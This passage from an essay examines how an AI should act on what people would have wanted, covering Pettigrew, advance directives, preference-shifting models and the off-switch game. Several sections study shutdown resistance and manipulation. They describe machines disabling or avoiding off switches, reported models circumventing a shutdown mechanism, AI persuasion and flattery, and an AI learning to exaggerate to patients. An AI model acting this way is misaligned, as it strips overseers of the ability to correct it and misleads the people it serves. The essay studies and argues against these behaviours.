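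According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objects that Pettigrew's method treats Ruth's future selves like other people whose votes she has to count, and that it assumes we can compare ratings made by different selves. The comparison matters a great deal here. If mothers simply use higher numbers, so that Ruth's later 9 means what she would now call a 7, having a child scores 7 − 3w, which is below 8 − w whatever the weight.

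### When the earlier values are gone

With dementia, a person's earlier and later preferences can differ even more sharply. In *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, Vogelstein describes Jane, who was proud of her intellect and independence. She wrote that if she ever had severe dementia, she would want no life-saving treatment, not even antibiotics. She now has severe dementia, but she is happy and enjoys games and television. She no longer seems to understand the idea of dignity that led her to write the instruction. She then catches an infection that will kill her without antibiotics.

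Her doctors know what the earlier Jane wanted without a predictor, because she wrote it down, but they have to decide whether it still counts. Some philosophers say the instruction doesn't bind her because she is now a different person, but this relies on a disputed theory of personal identity. Vogelstein argues instead that we respect someone's autonomy by honouring the desires she has now, provided she is competent to hold them. Jane has no such desires about treatment, so he concludes that her doctors should act for her wellbeing and give her the antibiotics. He limits this to patients who have really lost their earlier values, since someone who is unconscious or delirious may still have hers.

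A more radical argument is that for patients like Jane, "what she would have wanted" is incoherent, indeterminate or irrelevant. Suppose we ask what a competent Jane would want if she fully grasped what her present life is like from the inside. Living that life involves lacking the concepts a competent Jane would use to judge it, so perhaps nobody could both have those concepts and fully grasp what it is like to lack them. If we ask instead about a competent Jane who has only been told she would be content, she might keep her instruction or drop it, and perhaps nothing in her history determines which. We can get a definite answer by asking about Jane exactly as she was when she wrote the instruction, but then we need a reason why her outlook at that time should govern the life of someone who no longer shares it.

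Defenders of earlier values think there is such a reason. Ronald Dworkin argued in 1993 that people care about the shape of their whole lives as well as how they feel from day to day. On this view, Jane still has an interest in not ending her life in dependence, even after she has forgotten it. John Davis, whose work Vogelstein discusses, suggests that former desires usually seem not to matter because stronger ones have replaced them. If you once wanted to attend every Red Sox game and no longer do, you now want something else more, such as time with your family. Jane has no competent new desire that could replace her old one.

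Davis is right that the baseball fan is a poor guide to Jane's case, but this only removes a reason to ignore her instruction. Dworkin gives a reason to follow it, and how strong that reason is depends on how much a life's overall shape matters compared with years of contentment. People disagree about that even when they agree on every fact about Jane. An AI could be more useful earlier in the illness, by looking for signs that a patient still holds some of her old values. Vogelstein accepts that people with more moderate dementia may still have desires that count towards their autonomy.

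### Forecasts that come true because the AI made them

Parenthood and dementia change people regardless of AI, but an AI assistant can also change the person whose choices it predicts. Suppose an assistant predicts that Ruth will come to love true-crime podcasts, so it recommends little else. Six months later, she listens to them every day. The prediction was right, but perhaps only because the assistant kept recommending them.

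Sealing the prediction in advance, as in the café experiment, stops the AI from revising it, but the AI could still change what Ruth wants. To detect this, developers would also need a randomly chosen group for whom the AI makes predictions without revealing them or acting on them. If the AI is right about 80 per cent of the people it advises and 55 per cent of those in this group, its influence probably explains much of its apparent foresight.

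Experiments show that talking with an AI can change people's opinions. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported on almost 77,000 people who discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added much less, which is mildly reassuring about assistants that know their users well. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

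An AI can influence people without anyone intending it to. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with an AI. Those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers more highly, so a developer who trains a model on users' approval may be training it to have this effect.

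A forecast can influence the person who hears it. Gupta (2026), in *Struggling with a hard life choice*, reports that talking to an AI avatar of their older self can guide people who are stuck on a difficult decision, and that the question is what information to give the avatar. Ruth may become more likely to have children after talking to an older Ruth with grown-up children, and less likely after talking to one who spent those years travelling, so either avatar could turn out to be accurate.

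### A model in which the AI can change the reward

In the assistance games described earlier, the parameter θ, which stands for what the human cares about, never changes. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, θ describes the person's whole state of mind, including beliefs and moods, and the AI's action a can affect both the world's next state s′ and the person's next state of mind θ′:

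probability of (s′, θ′), given s, θ and a

Each state of mind has its own reward function, R_θ, which gives the person's rating of every action the AI might take, including actions it would take when she is in a different state of mind. For example, someone who is sober can rate what an assistant would do when she is drunk.

Their main example is Bob, who is either in his natural state or a conspiracy theorist. At each step, the AI either shows him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, or does nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob gives 10 points to the AI doing nothing and −100 to being shown the theories. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives −100 to the AI doing nothing and 100 to being shown them.

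Suppose the AI adds up the ratings Bob gives at each of ten steps and picks the plan with the highest total. If it does nothing, it gets 10 × 10 = 100 points. If it shows him theories throughout, it loses 100 points at the first step and gains 100 at each of the other nine, for a total of 800. So it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, although natural Bob would have given that plan −1,000 points.

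Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose ratings count. Four of them show the range of results:

| Ratings the AI uses | What it does to Bob, who starts in his natural state |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each step | Converts him, if there are at least three steps |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone |
| Every possible Bob's, each of whom must find the plan at least as good as doing nothing | Leaves him alone |

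Using the starting ratings works well for natural Bob. But if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the AI would keep him one, and would convert him back if he ever changed his mind. Requiring every possible Bob to agree is safe, but often leaves the AI with no action it is allowed to take.

Carroll and colleagues count extrapolated volition as another option, in which the AI always uses one privileged set of ratings. Somebody has to decide which set to use, and acting on it can still change the person. In their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek most wants to be a poet, but living as a poet would make him hate it. An AI that serves his ambition would make him a poet and keep him one long after he stopped wanting to be one.

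Bob's case seems easy, since hardly anyone thinks the AI should convert him. Carroll and colleagues then describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but would be glad of once she had some energy. Her numerical ratings are identical to Bob's. Many people would say that the AI should nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule based only on these ratings can give both answers.

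The numbers leave out an obvious difference between Bob and Diana, which is that conspiracy theories are usually false and exercise really does help. Carroll and colleagues accept that their descriptions are incomplete, but doubt that designers could include everything relevant in practice. Considering accuracy also doesn't help with Ruth, who could have a child or not without believing anything false.

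### What would she have wanted without the AI?

A natural way to limit an AI's influence is to compare what a person wants with what she would have wanted without the AI. Carroll and colleagues define an AI as influencing someone if her states of mind over time have different probabilities under its policy than if it had done nothing. This definition requires another claim about counterfactual preferences. To know whether the assistant has influenced Ruth, we have to know how she would have developed without it, which nobody can observe.

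We also have to decide what "without the AI" means. Without her assistant, Ruth might ask her sister, use a search engine or switch to a rival assistant. Suppose she has a 60 per cent chance of wanting a child after a year with her assistant. The chance would have been 40 per cent if she had talked to her sister instead, and 70 per cent if she had used the rival. The assistant has made her either 20 percentage points more likely to want a child or 10 points less likely, depending on which alternative we compare it with.

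Researchers who study social media have the same difficulty. Carroll and colleagues list several baselines that these researchers have used for a platform's recommendations: posts in chronological order, another recommendation system, random posts, or no platform at all. None is neutral. Chronological order, for instance, favours whoever posts most often.

Switching the AI off doesn't show what the person would have wanted without it, either. In an experiment published in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned users of the social network X to see posts chosen by its algorithm or posts in chronological order. Users who switched to the algorithm moved towards more conservative views on some political questions, but those who switched away from it showed no comparable change. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following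 after switching it off. Someone who stops using an assistant after five years may likewise keep many of the interests and habits it gave her.

Kanwal and Tran conclude that developers should govern an AI's influence on people's preferences instead of trying to eliminate it. Under their proposal, constructive alignment, an AI tries to improve a person's wellbeing within five constraints:

- It shouldn't set her immediate wants against her deeper goals and values.
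- She should still endorse what happened when she looks back.
- Her preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from a chosen baseline.
- The factual beliefs behind her preferences shouldn't become less accurate.
- The less certain the AI is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The constraints partly make up for one another's weaknesses. Conspiracy-theorist Bob would endorse his conversion when he looked back, but the conversion would make his beliefs less accurate. The third constraint has a gap, though. In Kanwal and Tran's formula, the AI's influence at time t is

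distance between (average θ with the AI) and (average θ under the baseline)

The formula averages over all the ways a person might develop. Suppose Ruth would have stayed undecided about religion without the AI, but with it is equally likely to become devout or fiercely atheist. On a scale from −1 (fiercely atheist) to 1 (devout), the average is zero either way, so the formula would show no influence. Comparing the whole range of outcomes would reveal it.

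Designers still have to choose the baseline and how much movement to allow. Kanwal and Tran say the right baseline depends on the setting, and that for an AI tutor it might be a human tutor rather than no teaching. They also acknowledge that comparing with no intervention can fail when a person's preferences are already developing in a harmful way, as in addiction. If a gambler would have kept gambling without the AI, an assistant that helps him stop has influenced him a great deal. A designer who wants to permit this could instead compare him with the person he would have been had he never started gambling, but nobody can observe that version of him either.

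## How should an AI act when it cannot be sure what the person would have chosen?

An AI may have to act for the gambler, or for Nora, without being sure what they would have chosen. Uncertainty alone isn't a good reason to do nothing. A doctor may prescribe an antibiotic before the lab results arrive because it will probably help and is unlikely to do harm. By this reasoning, an AI could act on a 70 per cent chance that a person would have chosen something, if that figure is right and a mistake would do little harm. An AI can often reduce its uncertainty more easily than the doctor can, by asking the person what she wants.

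### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a machine has a reason to let a person overrule it. In this small assistance game, the machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch the machine off.

Suppose Ruth's assistant finds a cheap holiday with no refunds. It gives a 60 per cent chance that the trip is worth 10 to her and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. If Ruth never makes mistakes about what she wants, the options have these average values:

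- Book without asking: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Do nothing: 0
- Ask Ruth: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Asking is worth 4 more than booking because Ruth stops the booking in exactly the cases where it would hurt her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that asking a faultless person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. An assistant that was 99 per cent sure about the trip would still gain 0.1 by asking.

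The gain depends on Ruth's answer reflecting what she wants. If lightning switched the assistant off half the time, waiting for it would be worth only 1, and the assistant would do better to book at once.

Ruth may misread the dates or answer in a bad mood. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

Asking beats booking without asking only while e is below 0.4, the assistant's own chance of being wrong. When a good trip gains as much as a bad one loses, asking is better only if Ruth is less likely than the assistant to be wrong. An assistant that was 95 per cent sure would ask only if her error rate was below 5 per cent.

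Unequal stakes can make the threshold much lower. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which an assistant thinks a hotel is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answers are never misleading. If more than about 1.2 per cent of them are misleading, asking is no longer worthwhile, because she would usually lose far more by wrongly refusing the hotel than by wrongly accepting it.

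Neth also distinguishes deferring to an answer from listening to it. Suppose Ruth's error rate is 45 per cent and she says no to the holiday. The chance that the trip is good and she refuses by mistake is 0.6 × 0.45, or 27 per cent, compared with 0.4 × 0.55, or 22 per cent, that it is bad and she refuses correctly. So an assistant that listened to her and then did whatever looked best would still book the trip.

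That isn't always a fault. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, proved that when people make mistakes, a machine with a correct model of them can serve them better by sometimes disobeying than by following every order. But overruling Ruth helps her only if the assistant's figures for both her preferences and her mistakes are right.

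### When the machine's figures are wrong

Suppose the assistant is 95 per cent sure that Ruth will like the trip when the evidence supports only 60 per cent, and that Ruth errs 10 per cent of the time. The assistant calculates that booking is worth 9 points and asking 8.5, so it books. Booking is actually worth 2 and asking 5, so its overconfidence leaves Ruth 3 points worse off. It also doesn't ask the question that might have exposed its mistake. Too little confidence is a problem as well, because a machine with too much doubt makes poor use of what it knows. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

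*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can make an off switch useless. In its example, there is a 10 per cent chance that the machine counts a large loss as a large gain. In half of those cases, the action it rates highest loses the person 50, which reduces her average result by 2.5 per game. She can never win more than 2, so she can't come out ahead on average whatever orders she gives. Ordering a shutdown doesn't help, because the machine wrongly calculates that carrying on is better. If its designers instead make it obey shutdown orders without weighing them, she can gain 0.9 on average. Even this can fail if the machine can avoid the situations in which the switch works.

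A model of someone's preferences can also leave something out. If the assistant considers price and weather but doesn't know that Ruth hates flying, it will take her refusals for mistakes. Milli and colleagues found that machines whose models lacked relevant features obeyed too little, while machines whose models included irrelevant ones obeyed more than they needed to, which is the safer error. They suggest a trial period in which the machine obeys every order and checks whether its model can explain each one. If the model often can't, something is probably missing and the machine should keep obeying. In simulations, this check helped machines with missing features and did no harm to the others.

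An AI can also mistake indecision for error. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider people who have to choose between two options they can't compare. They may choose differently the next time, and an AI that assumes people can rank any two options will treat the change as irrational. It would then have less reason to defer to them. Letting people say that neither option is better would avoid this.

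### When the machine has nothing left to learn

An assistant can learn about Ruth without asking her. If her emails would show for certain whether she wants the holiday, reading them is worth 6, which is as much as asking a Ruth who never makes mistakes and more than asking the real Ruth. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that a capable machine might therefore avoid being shut down, learn all it can about what people want, and then act on its conclusions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of information could give a machine a reason to disable its off switch.

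If the assistant reaches the right conclusions, this may do Ruth no harm. But people want an off switch mainly in case the machine becomes confident in wrong conclusions, and by then it expects to gain nothing from letting them use the switch.

Giving the machine doubts that no evidence could resolve doesn't solve the problem because, as Arbital points out, it would average over them. If nothing Ruth said or did could change the assistant's 60 per cent, booking would be worth 2 and the assistant would book. The same could happen with Phil, whose records may never settle what he would have decided about the respirator.

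Some designers try to make the machine obey without relying on its uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues would give shutdown instructions absolute priority over every other goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses several separate goals, with a penalty tied to whether the off switch still works. Such designs protect people from a machine that has misjudged what they want, but they don't improve its judgment, and the machine will obey even when the person is wrong.

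These results all concern idealized machines. Neth notes that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to maximizing expected value. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment in which some models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes got around a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

### When the person's answer isn't the target

Ruth is usually the best authority on what she wants now. But extrapolated volition and full-information accounts define the target as what an idealized version of her would want, so her real answer is only evidence about it. In the formula, e becomes the chance that she and her idealized self would answer differently. The more the idealization changes her, the larger e is likely to be, and the less reason the AI has to do what she says.

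Even when the only change is that the person has some extra information, e can be very hard to estimate. The imagined trial of knee surgery couldn't rule out that all the patients who declined while uninformed would still decline once informed, or that all of them would change their minds. An AI could treat Nora's uninformed refusal as decisive, or as proof that she would accept if she knew more, without contradicting the trial. The hospital can avoid this problem by informing her and asking again. But nobody can ask a version of her who knows everything, so the AI's assumption about e would determine how much her real answer counts.

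A machine may have reason to defer less when it has information the person lacks. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They found that under the best joint strategy, the machine sometimes avoids shutdown even when it is helping a perfectly rational person. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can even make the machine defer less.

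An AI that aims only for good results might also mislead people. Kazeev and Phan point out in *Position* that patients with inflated confidence in a treatment are more likely to stick to it, so such an AI could learn to exaggerate. They want honesty to be a fixed limit on what an AI may do, even when misleading someone would lead to a better outcome. An assistant could then tell Nora that she has misunderstood the risks, but could not frighten her into the choice it predicts her wiser self would make.

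### Asking first or acting first

An AI that never asks what the user wants will sometimes do the wrong thing, but asking about everything is annoying. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model list what the user might want, with a probability for each possibility. It then simulates the answers to a possible question and estimates how much they would improve its decision on average. It asks only if the improvement exceeds a penalty for bothering the user. With a faultless Ruth, asking about the holiday improves the result by 4, well above a penalty of 0.5. If the stakes were 0.1 instead of 10, the improvement would be only 0.04, and the assistant should decide without asking.

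Dong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. But it relies on the model's own probability estimates, so a model that is overconfident about what people want will ask too rarely.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to household tasks. The method satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model specially trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did better than a model that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask less as they reasoned more. Language models played the users in these tests, and real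 people may give vaguer answers.

*CAPTURE* (2026) gives a rule for unreliable answers. The AI should ask the user when its own chance of error is greater than the answer's chance of error plus the burden of asking. Suppose the assistant has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong, Ruth has a 10 per cent chance, and bothering her is as bad as another 5 per cent chance of error. The assistant should ask, because 40 is more than 15. If asking is no bother, the threshold is the same as in the holiday example. The rule assumes that a wrong yes and a wrong no are equally likely. *CAPTURE* also defines the right answer partly by what the user confirms, which is reasonable for a holiday but impossible when the target is an idealized choice.

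Sometimes the AI has to ask long before it needs the answer. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, between a quarter and a third of hospitalized adults lack the capacity to make key decisions when they arise. Many have left no instructions, and those that exist are often too vague or don't fit the situation. To ask in advance, an AI has to foresee which decisions will come up, and the person has to predict what she would want in circumstances she has never experienced.

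Acting first makes sense when the person can easily undo the result. Suppose Ruth can cancel the holiday within a day for a fee of 1. If she always notices and cancels a bad trip, booking first is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1, or 5.6. Asking her first is worth slightly less, 0.6 × 10 − 0.5, or 5.5. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that asking often added nothing when users could easily correct the AI afterwards. But if Ruth misses a fifth of the bad bookings, the value of booking first falls to about 4.9. In the choice-blindness experiments, people often failed to notice that they had been given something they hadn't chosen.

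An AI can prefer reversible actions without knowing what the person would have chosen, but it does have to know what she can undo, how hard that would be, and whether she will notice the change. Ruth can delete a podcast app more easily than she can lose a taste for true crime. A preference for reversible actions can also favour one side of a dispute. If Phil's daughter leaves his respirator on today, she can turn it off tomorrow, but she can't reverse turning it off. If she applied this rule every day, she would never turn it off, even if he would have wanted her to.

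### Acting only on agreement or high confidence

When a counterfactual doesn't specify enough about the circumstances, an AI could act only if every plausible reading gives the same answer. It could hand Fred box B, but it would leave the decision in Phil's case to his daughter because the readings conflict.

The AI doesn't have to decide which reading is correct, but somebody has to decide which ones are plausible. A long enough list will nearly always include one that gives a different answer from the rest. The AI also has to predict the answer under each reading. If there are five readings and it has an independent 90 per cent chance of being right about each, it has only a 59 per cent chance of being right about all five. Its errors are unlikely to be independent, because one model makes all five predictions, so the predictions may agree because they share a mistake.

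An AI could instead abstain unless it is confident enough. The right threshold depends on the stakes. If a correct guess gains G and a wrong one loses L, acting is better than doing nothing when

probability of being right > L / (G + L)

For Ruth's holiday, the threshold is 50 per cent. If her loss from a bad trip were 90 instead of 10, the threshold would be 90 per cent. This is one reason a single fixed threshold works badly, as Dong and colleagues found when they compared different tasks and losses.

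In 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues argued that language models guess too readily because most tests give a wrong answer the same score as "I don't know". They proposed telling the model how confident it must be to answer and setting the penalty for errors to match. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a right answer would gain one point and a wrong answer would lose nine.

Even a well-chosen threshold is useful only if the AI is calibrated for the kind of question it faces, and nobody can check that calibration when the question is what an idealized version of the person would choose. Abstaining also leaves the default in place, which for Phil means staying on the respirator.

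### Helping the person choose

An assistant could put most of its effort into helping people make decisions, so that it has less need to infer them. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* argues that a decision a patient made herself deserves more weight than even an accurate prediction. Her decision is direct evidence of a preference she formed, and it is also an act by which she tells other people what they may do to her. The paper takes the second point from the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who thought it was a mistake to treat advance directives only as evidence of what someone would choose.

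If they are right, an AI shouldn't discount Nora's considered refusal just because it predicts that a wiser Nora would accept. It can still tell her what it thinks she has overlooked. A sceptic could reply that following a choice based on a serious misunderstanding is a poor way to respect the person. That is a good reason to correct the misunderstanding while she can still respond, but a much weaker reason to overrule her once she can't.

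Predictions can help in this process if the person sees them. An AI might tell someone who is planning her care that most people like her would want resuscitation if they had at least a 30 per cent chance of leaving hospital alive. She can agree that this describes her, reject it, or work out how she differs. The same paper describes an app that simulates life in possible future health states to help people record their wishes. Web-based planning tools have improved people's knowledge and led more of them to document their wishes, although efforts to promote care planning in general have had mixed results.

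An AI that helps in this way must know which facts matter to the person and how to describe them fairly, though it doesn't have to predict her answer. As with Ruth's operation, the AI's wording could determine the answer she gives. According to the paper, AI tools may nudge people towards particular choices, oversimplify difficult trade-offs or invent information. An assistant could describe the operation in terms of both survival and death, ask again on another day, and treat a changed answer as a sign that she needs more help.

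The assistant could also ask her who should decide if she no longer can, and whether she would want a machine involved. Mainz (2023) argues in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences* that higher-order preferences, meaning preferences about one's own preferences or how others treat them, give a reason against using such predictors, though perhaps not a decisive one. Asking early could reveal whether a particular patient has this objection, but it is too late to ask Phil, and John Storar could never have answered.
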